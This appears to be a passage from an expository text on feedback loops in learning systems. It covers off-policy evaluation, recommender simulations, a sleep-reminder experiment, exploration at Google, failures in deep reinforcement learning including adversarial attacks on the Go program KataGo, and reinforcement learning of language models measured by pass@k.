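In the video service from the opening example, the subscriber would watch four in ten comedies and six in ten documentaries. Suppose the service had filled each place at random, with a 90 per cent chance of a comedy and a 10 per cent chance of a documentary. After 1,000 places, the log would contain about 900 comedies, 360 of them watched, and 100 documentaries, 60 of them watched. The company wants to know what share of videos the subscriber would watch if the split were even. The plain average of the log is 0.42, which is too low. With weighting, each comedy counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each documentary counts 0.5/0.1, or 5. The watched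 comedies then contribute 200 and the watched documentaries 300, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives the correct share, 0.5.

This works because an item makes up a share μ of the log on average, and the weight π/μ turns that share into π. The method requires the old policy to have had some chance of showing every item that the new policy might show, a condition called full support.

If the service had shown only comedies, the log would contain 1,000 comedies, 400 of them watched, each with a weight of 0.5. The estimate for an even split would be 0.2, although the true value would still be 0.5. The missing 0.3 is the contribution of the documentaries, which would fill half the places with an expected reward of 0.6 each. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) likewise describes the bias as the expected reward of the actions that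 the logging policy never chose. A longer log of comedies would not reduce this bias, because there would still be no documentary records to weight.

The error matters more when a company uses the estimates to choose a policy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning can then fail catastrophically. In the example, a policy of showing only comedies gets an estimate of 0.4 and a policy of showing only documentaries gets 0, so the company would keep showing comedies. If it had scored a watched title as 0 and an ignored one as −1, comedies would get −0.6 and documentaries would still get 0. The company would then prefer documentaries, or any other category it had never shown, no matter how bad.

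Very small probabilities cause a milder problem, in which estimates are correct on average but any single one can be badly wrong. If each place had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a documentary, a log of 1,000 places would contain about one documentary, with a weight of 500. The estimate for an even split would then be about 0.7 if the subscriber watched that documentary and 0.2 if she did not.

Many real systems always pick the option with the highest score, so every other option has zero probability of being shown. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator for such rules. It relies on cases near the point where the rule switches from one action to another, because the log contains both actions there. The video service could compare subscribers whose documentary scores fell just above and just below the cutoff, but it would still learn nothing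 about subscribers whose scores were far below it.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Few researchers have access to a platform's records, and experiments on live platforms are usually short. Much of the research on repeated retraining therefore uses simulated users.

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user gets a fixed amount of enjoyment, or utility, from each item and on average knows 98 per cent of it in advance. Users never choose the same item twice. At each step, a user picks the item with the highest product of known utility and n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place counts for only 16 per cent of its known utility, so a user would choose an item with a known utility of 0.15 at the top of the list over one with 0.9 in tenth place.

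The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by each user's true utility. They measured the similarity of two users' choices with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. When they trained the recommenders only once, the choices of the users a system treated as most alike became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, all four common recommenders made users' choices more similar than the ideal one did, and the similarity kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility.

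Users who got less utility generally made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour. One possible reason is that a simplified model of tastes represents unusual users badly and steers them towards what others choose. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both raise utility and reduce this similarity.

More recent simulations start from records of real purchases. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon histories of 2,191 customers, treating each of 1,561 product categories as an item. They trained seven recommenders on six months of data, then simulated two more years with monthly updates. For each purchase, a customer took one of 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chose from a list made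 up of 40 per cent popular items, 40 per cent items from their own history and 20 per cent random unfamiliar ones.

The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a single item. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average customer's Gini coefficient fell by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, so individual customers were spreading their purchases more evenly. With most recommenders, however, the Gini coefficient for all customers combined rose, so total demand became more concentrated.

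A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a shop sells tea, novels, coffee and vitamins. One customer buys nine packets of tea and one of coffee, and another buys nine novels and one packet of coffee. The Gini coefficient is 0.4 for each customer, counting only the products that customer buys, and 0.425 for the shop's total sales across all four products. The shop then recommends coffee and vitamins to both customers, and each buys five packets of coffee and five of vitamins, so their purchases are now identical. Their individual coefficients fall to 0, while the coefficient for total sales rises to 0.5 because nobody buys tea or novels any more.

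The results depended heavily on the recommender. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between customers and items, recommended only the 20 most popular items. At full adoption, it raised the average similarity between customers by 110 per cent. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven, lowered similarity by up to 33 per cent and left total demand about as concentrated as it was without recommendations.

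A second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening records from the music service Last.fm and followed diversity over time. At the end of the two simulated years, individual diversity was again mostly higher at higher adoption rates, slightly for Amazon and clearly for Last.fm. Collective concentration depended on the recommender and the dataset. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini coefficient for Amazon rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption, while the changes for Last.fm were small.

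Within each run, however, individual diversity fell over the two years at every adoption rate, although higher adoption raised its starting level. The 2026 paper concludes that the feedback loop narrows individual consumption over time, and that comparing only the final results hides this.

The decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when recommendations had no effect on purchases, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The simulation's rules for independent choice draw heavily on popular items and past purchases, which could narrow a customer's choices without any recommender. The measure may also contribute, because a customer who has bought three different items once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, and a longer history leaves more room for unevenness. Comparing runs with different adoption rates therefore gives better evidence of the recommender's effect than the trend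 within a run.

Simulations let researchers follow a system for as long as they like, change one rule at a time and avoid experimenting on real people. They can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect, but not that real users behave as assumed. In *T-RECS* (2021), Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and similar systems and found that 12 had been developed independently, mostly with custom software. Studies of the same phenomenon also defined and measured it differently, so their results are hard to reconcile. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their simulated customers are not sensitive to price, loyal to brands or drawn to novelty. They also cite Lee and Hosanagar's field experiment on a retail site, in which collaborative filtering increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity. That result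 makes it more plausible that the pattern occurs outside simulations.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

A randomised experiment on a Chinese video platform suggests how a small change in what users are shown can affect what the system later recommends. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10 per cent of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 of the others.

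The platform promoted a reminder by adding a constant to its ranking score, which made the reminder more likely to appear in a user's feed but didn't guarantee that it would. The platform stopped adding the constant for a user once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so the boost changed at most one video per person, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. During the campaign, 18.48 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.26 per cent of the control group.

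Late-night use in the treated group was 14.75 per cent higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. For people who received one only because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 92.85 per cent and total use by 13.51 per cent. Both estimates assume that the boost affected people only by putting a reminder in their feed.

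Two checks support the basic result. Among people who did not open the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, the treated and control groups used it about equally. The boost also had no detectable effect on how long people watched live streams, which the short-video ranking system does not select. The reminders may have worked slightly as intended for people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treated group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

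The effects continued after the platform removed the boost. Late-night use was 6.9 per cent higher in the first week after the campaign and still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth. Total use was between 0.8 and 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for total use is weaker, because the increase was significant only at the 10 per cent level in three of those six weeks.

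### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues propose that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they wanted, and so had received little evidence of their interest. The reminders produced new evidence, and the platform then changed its recommendations. The researchers call this forced exploration.

In their model, a user's ideal share of celebrity content is θ, and the platform's current estimate, which is also the share it shows, is m₀. After a period of feedback, the new estimate is (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ. The number ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feedback is more informative. Changing the policy has a cost, so the platform does it only if the estimate has moved far enough:

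ω|θ − m₀| > Δ.

The platform keeps its policy unchanged when a new estimate is within a threshold Δ of the current one. This range of estimates is the inaction zone, and Δ rises with the cost of an update.

For example, suppose the platform shows 10 per cent celebrity content to a user who would prefer 50 per cent, and Δ is 0.1. If routine feedback has an ω of 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04 and the policy stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the platform starts showing 30 per cent. It keeps doing so after the campaign because the change is now part of its ordinary policy.

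Unlike the service in the documentary example, which had no evidence, the platform here has some evidence but not enough to justify a change. The model allows only one period of feedback before the decision. If evidence accumulated instead, four periods of routine feedback would cross the threshold in this example. The error would therefore be permanent only if routine feedback contained no information or the platform discarded it. Luo and colleagues describe the threshold as a simplified representation of the obstacles to updating, and they did not observe such a threshold in the platform's software.

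The content of the feeds provides some evidence for their explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of videos about games was 3.89 per cent higher in the treated group's feeds than in the control group's. The share was also higher for anime (2.45 per cent) and celebrities (0.58 per cent), while the share for books fell by 2.41 per cent. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained the most. One would expect this pattern if the platform had revised its estimates of users' tastes. However, people who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, which could change their feeds without correcting any earlier error.

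The researchers also divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them in the week before the campaign. They expected the largest change in the middle, because the platform already showed the top group plenty of celebrity content and, they argued, already had a firm estimate that the bottom groups had little interest in it.

| Earlier share of celebrity videos | Control group's share during the campaign | Relative change in the treated group |
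|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 5.92% | −0.05% |
| Second fifth | 2.38% | +1.13% |
| Middle fifth | 1.58% | +1.71% |
| Fourth fifth | 1.12% | +0.62% |
| Lowest fifth | 0.74% | +0.62% |

The estimates follow the expected order, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The test also covers only the campaign week, whereas the model predicts that the lasting change in policy comes afterwards. The prediction is also not very precise. If the platform had wrongly settled on a low estimate for some users, as in the documentary example, they would be in the lowest group, where one might then expect the largest correction.

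### Other explanations for the increase

The reminders might have increased viewing because they were new, or because the celebrities made staying on the app more attractive. Luo and colleagues argue that novelty would mainly affect viewing of the reminders themselves, and that persuasion would fade once the campaign ended. But the effect on late-night use fell by about half as soon as the campaign ended, so its duration alone does not rule out persuasion. The changes across many categories of content are harder to explain by persuasion.

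Luo and colleagues also tested whether the videos had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, by separating what the platform recommended from the proportion of recommended videos that users played. Advertising should make people more willing to play celebrity videos and related content in particular. Instead, people played a higher proportion of recommendations in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrities. The researchers suggest that the platform had become better at choosing individual videos within each category. They could not fully rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the platform as a whole, although the lack of any effect on live-stream viewing counts against this.

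People may also have formed a habit of staying up later. By the seventh and eighth weeks, late-night use was still higher but total use was not detectably higher, which is consistent with some people having moved their viewing to later hours. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because it would not account for the changes in the feeds, but it could have contributed to the lasting effect on late-night use.

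The platform trains its models on everyone's responses, so data from treated users could also have changed what control users saw. This spillover would have made the two groups more alike and probably reduced the measured effects, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds. The spillover was probably limited, since only one user in ten was in the treated group.

The experiment shows that the boost increased use, but it provides only indirect evidence that the platform's learning caused the part of the increase that lasted. A more direct test would have needed a third group that received the boost but whose responses the platform did not train on.

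If the proposed explanation is right, the campaign failed because the platform had underestimated what would keep some users watching, and correcting that error increased the late-night viewing that the campaign was meant to reduce. More accurate predictions of viewing do not necessarily benefit the viewer. Luo and colleagues had no data on sleep or well-being, so they could not say whether the additional viewing left users worse off.

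### Measuring the value of exploration at Google

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2024) directly tested whether data from exploration improve a recommender, using a short-video platform that serves billions of users. They explain why an ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a system, tends to miss the benefits of exploration. The group with exploration immediately sees more videos that may not suit it. What the system learns takes longer to matter, and both groups benefit from it because they share training data and a catalogue.

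Su and colleagues separated the training data in an experiment on 5 per cent of the platform's traffic. One group used the normal system, which did not explore on purpose. The other used a form of Thompson sampling, which ranked videos by scores drawn at random from the range of plausible values. The researchers trained one model on each group's data, then ran each model in the same system without exploration. The model trained on the exploration data made less uncertain predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, an advantage that grew over three months. Because the two models differed only in their training data, this experiment is better evidence that exploration improves learning than the sleep-reminder experiment.

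When both groups share a catalogue and users in the exploration group make an unknown video popular, the normal system begins to recommend it to the control group too. Also, if 5 per cent of users explore the entire catalogue, they spread their attention over so many videos that few gain a noticeable audience. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users would see only a particular 5 per cent of the catalogue, and an equally large control group would see only a different 5 per cent. They often kept each creator's videos together so that one creator's success could not affect both groups.

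In the exploration group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos that resembled what the user had watched before. Once a video received a set number of positive responses, it had to compete normally for recommendations. Su and colleagues then counted how many videos passed various levels of popularity without further help.

| Positive responses after exploration ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
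|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase was about 50 per cent at most levels, including the highest. This suggests that the normal system had been overlooking videos that could attract very large audiences, not just videos with a small following. Part of the increase came instead from creators in the exploration group, who responded by making more videos that succeeded. A video also kept the record of positive responses it had built up during exploration, which may have helped it in the normal ranking.

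More successful videos do not necessarily mean that users are better off, so Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment in which they hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. They measured the number of satisfied daily active users, meaning people who had at least some interactions that a model predicted they would rate as satisfying in a survey. This number fell as they hid more of the catalogue, and the loss grew over time. Within the range they tested, the loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that users could discover.

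Su and colleagues infer from this that a larger selection of discoverable videos would increase satisfaction. The inference goes beyond the experiment, which removed videos at random and added no newly discovered ones. Random removal can take away a user's established favourites, and losing those may matter more than gaining an equal number of new videos. They also warn that the relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefits may level off as the catalogue grows.

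They also tested a neural linear bandit, a method that can explore during normal ranking. The ranking network represents each pairing of a user and a video as a list of numbers φ, and the method calculates the uncertainty of the predicted score as σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. The matrix Σ summarises the combinations of users and videos in the training data, and σ² sets the overall amount of uncertainty. This is the same kind of quantity as the bonus for unusual applicants in the lending example. The system draws each video's score from a normal distribution with that variance and ranks the videos by the results, so a video unlike those in the data has a better chance of an occasional high rank. In practice, the uncertainty was greater for newer and less popular videos.

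In a six-week test with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group, the neural linear bandit increased the number of satisfied daily active users, and users responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics. When the researchers divided both users and videos between the test groups, the number of videos that passed 100 positive responses within a week rose by 5.33 per cent, far less than the 119.4 per cent they had achieved with reserved places. The bandit can raise the rank of an uncertain video only after the retrieval stage has selected it, whereas the system with reserved places had a separate retrieval process for new and little-watched videos.

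## Early experience and undetected weaknesses in reinforcement learning

A recommender's choices mainly determine which items it receives responses to. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so the policy determines which situations the agent meets. Suppose a game has ten rooms in a row, and the agent returns to the start whenever it fails. An agent that gets through each room half the time reaches the tenth room in one game out of 512, while an agent that gets through each room nine times in ten reaches it in 39 per cent of games. The weaker agent therefore has almost no data about the last room, even though the game scores every attempt correctly.

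Programs that learn board games have a similar problem. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling, who found that a program can learn important later positions less well when every training game starts from the opening position.

An agent can also fail because its neural network learns badly from adequate data. The two failures look the same from the outside, and researchers have run several experiments to try to distinguish them.

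### The primacy bias

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy, the value of each action, or both. The value of action a in situation s is the total reward the agent can expect afterwards,

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of times the agent updates its network for each step it takes in the environment. A high ratio gets more out of each observation, but the network may fit the earliest observations so closely that it can no longer learn properly from later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem after the human tendency to give too much weight to first impressions.

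In their most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), normally makes one update per step. The researchers let one agent collect 100 data points, updated its network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million more steps, the agent still had not recovered. Nobody would train a robot this way in practice, but an agent with only nine updates per step also did poorly.

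Nikishin and colleagues then gave the replay buffer of the failing nine-update agent to a new agent with a freshly initialised network. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. In another task, swinging up a pole on a cart, a failing agent had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts, so its buffer contained successes that its network had not learned from.

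The researchers describe a vicious circle in which a poor agent collects poor data and so stays poor. Their experiment suggests that the main cause of the agent's failure was how its network had been trained, not this circle, because the failing agent's data were good enough for a new network. However, the new agent also collected its own experience, so the test does not show that the old data alone would have been enough.

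The remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with three algorithms. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, and the Atari games use a different scale from the control tasks.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
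| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, control from numerical readings | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control from images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The confidence intervals for SAC overlap, so its improvement is less certain than the other two. Resets helped most at high replay ratios. They raised SAC's score by over 100 per cent at 32 updates per step, and SPR's by over 40 per cent at four. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the new layers could learn from everything in the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

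This failure differs from the hot stove effect, in which a learner drops an option and so lacks the data that would correct its estimate. A learner with the primacy bias has useful data, but its network cannot learn from it, so more exploration would not fix the problem.

### The tandem experiments

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only that one developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts this experiment to two neural networks that learned to play Atari games.

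The active network chose the actions during training, and the passive network learned only from the data this produced. Both had the same architecture and trained on the same batches in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. The passive network generally performed far worse. This effect appeared across 57 Atari games, in simpler control tasks and with other types of agent.

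For example, suppose an agent has four actions, one worth 10 and the others worth 6. It normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, but 1 per cent of the time it picks one of the four at random. Each inferior action then makes up only 0.25 per cent of the data. With so little data on an inferior action, a network's estimate of its value could drift up to 11 as a side effect of training on the others. If this happens to the active network, it starts taking that action, receives 6 and lowers the estimate. If it happens to the passive network, the active agent goes on choosing the best action, and the data contain little to correct the error. In testing, the passive network then takes the inferior action every time.

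The measurements fit this account. The two networks tended to assign similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to the others. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 per cent of situations, on average across the 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues examined several possible causes. One was bootstrapping, in which a network updates a value estimate partly from its own estimate of what comes next. This can spread inflated estimates from one situation to another. When the passive network used the active network's estimates instead, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active network, but most of the performance gap remained. Bootstrapping therefore contributed to the problem but was not its main cause. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, did not change the effect.

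Data coverage mattered more. The passive network did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, and a larger replay buffer delayed its decline. The network's tendency to generalise wrongly also mattered. In small control tasks, the performance gap between the two networks shrank as they were made wider and grew as they were made deeper. When they shared every layer except the last, the passive network played as well as the active one.

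The researchers also copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data that the original kept producing. The copy started with identical weights and therefore the same skill, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Letting the second network learn from its own mistakes helped most. The gap shrank substantially when the network's own experience made up 10 to 20 per cent of each training batch, and disappeared when it made up half. This may also explain why Nikishin and colleagues' new agent could learn from another agent's buffer, since it was soon adding its own data.

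In these experiments, agents corrected their errors when they chose their own data, and failed when they combined narrow data from another source with a network that extrapolated badly. Choosing their own data helped because, as with the video service described earlier, an agent tests the actions it overrates. It does not help with actions the agent underrates or situations its policy never produces.

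### A blind spot in a Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human under normal conditions.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses both outputs to examine possible continuations. Training then adjusts the first output to match the moves the search rated highest, and the second to predict who won. The rules of Go determine the result, so the reward is correct. But because KataGo plays both sides, nearly all the training games consist of positions that it tends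 to create.

Self-play can remove weaknesses, because a program that can exploit a mistake will do so when its own copy makes it. Some idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can exploit the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether KataGo had come close to such an equilibrium. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

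The adversary began with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position, but could not inspect its weights. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, then trained another adversary.

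The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more positions, counted in "visits" per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
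|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the rule against early passing, and the last two are for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

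Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, and it beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

Humans can do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than top human players. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, and said he could not be confident of doing so consistently.

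Other players have since used the ring attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. All four learned in broadly the same way as KataGo, so the weakness is not unique to one program.

### Scarce data and faulty generalisation

Wu's explanation, in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, involves both the network and the data. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the same liberties can be counted again as the total travels round, so a ring with four liberties might appear to have eight and look safe.

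To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted. Wu estimated that large rings that are in any danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play rarely rewarded the network for learning this more complicated method. As evidence, he noted that the misjudgement disappears when a position is edited to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason.

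*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The program learned entirely from its own games and reached the level of top human players. A retrained adversary still beat it with rings in 78 per cent of games, at 65,536 visits per move. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

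The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. This resembles the self-confirming equilibrium described earlier. Both copies of KataGo misjudge rings, so neither tries to exploit the mistake, and their games never reveal it. But this is an argument by elimination, since the researchers did not train a comparable program without self-play. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might not have the weakness.

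KataGo's later training provides more direct evidence that the shortage of data mattered. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions that already contained rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. Within two months, Wu saw the network's evaluation of many such positions change dramatically. The same convolutional architecture could learn at least part of what it had missed once the games included these positions.

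### Attempts to repair the weakness

The extra positions worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The adversary still used a ring, in a slightly different form.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks with more of this training, and a more thorough defence. For the latter, they alternated nine times between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. They then attacked each defended program again.

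| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, network of May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
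| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The elongated ring, for example, won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Each defended version learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but none could withstand every new variation, although people find the variations about equally easy to handle.

In *Beyond the Board*'s discussion of this work, Wu explains why a defence against one ring may not work against another. Rings differ in size, in the number of liberties, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in many other ways that affect the right move. Ordinary self-play explores the corresponding variety of fights between groups without rings, but the network applies too little of that knowledge to rings. Each adversary finds one or two of the resulting gaps, and nothing in its training pushes it to find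 the rest. Adding data about known attacks therefore fills some gaps but leaves many others.

The gift attack has a different explanation. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of this rule. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games and usually harmless there, so KataGo had plenty of data about it but very little about cases where the rule prevents the recapture. Wu's best guess is that the network had generalised from the harmless cases.

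Training against a wider range of opponents might find such gaps earlier. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of this idea in another two-player game. Policies trained against a population of opponents were harder to exploit than those of an agent trained alone, but a new agent trained specifically to beat them still won more than half its games against every one.

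KataGo has since released its own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, which earlier versions of KataGo had also mastered, so they do not show whether a newly trained adversary could beat the network.

### Language models with checkable answers

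Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Because the program is separate from the model, the rewards do not depend on the model's own evaluation of its answers.

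The model still learns only from its own attempts. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average and gets eight tries, there is a 92 per cent chance that all eight fail. Training then has no correct answer to reinforce, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

Training can also narrow the range of methods a model uses, even when several of them work. The usual measure of this range is entropy,

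H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer or method i. Entropy is zero if the model always does the same thing, and higher the more evenly it spreads its probability.

Suppose a model uses a common correct method with probability 0.6, a rarer correct method with probability 0.1 and a wrong method with probability 0.3. In a simple form of training called policy gradient, each method has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Each update changes the score in proportion to

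pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the method's reward and r̄ is the average reward, here 0.7. The score of the common method rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and that of the rarer one in proportion to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Both methods are always right, but the common one gains six times as much because the model uses it six times as often.

If small updates continue until the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the probability of the rarer correct method falls from 0.1 to about 0.04, and entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.38. Some of that loss is intended, because training has almost eliminated the wrong method. But entropy would have fallen only to 0.72 bits if the two correct methods had kept their original ratio.

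This calculation averages over all possible attempts, so the update rule causes the narrowing even without bad luck in sampling. Limited sampling adds to the narrowing, because a rare method that does not appear in a batch gets no credit. In a real model, the methods share billions of adjustable numbers, so the size of the effect can be quite different.

### Pass@k and the limits of the original model

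Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k with a large k roughly indicates the range of problems it can solve at least occasionally.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a model solves one problem in half its attempts and another in 5 per cent of them. Its average pass@1 is 27.5 per cent, and its average pass@64 is about 98 per cent. After training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 50 per cent, and pass@64 has fallen to 50 per cent.

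Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models they were trained from did as well or better with many, producing correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, without extending the range of problems they could solve.

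A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand. They also used programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass all the tests.

A later experiment found the same thing on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model solved after training. Before training, it got them all wrong when it always chose the most likely next word. With random sampling, the untrained model solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Training had made solutions the model could already produce more likely. But the experiment examined only problems that training had fixed, so one would expect the model to have had some chance of solving them beforehand.

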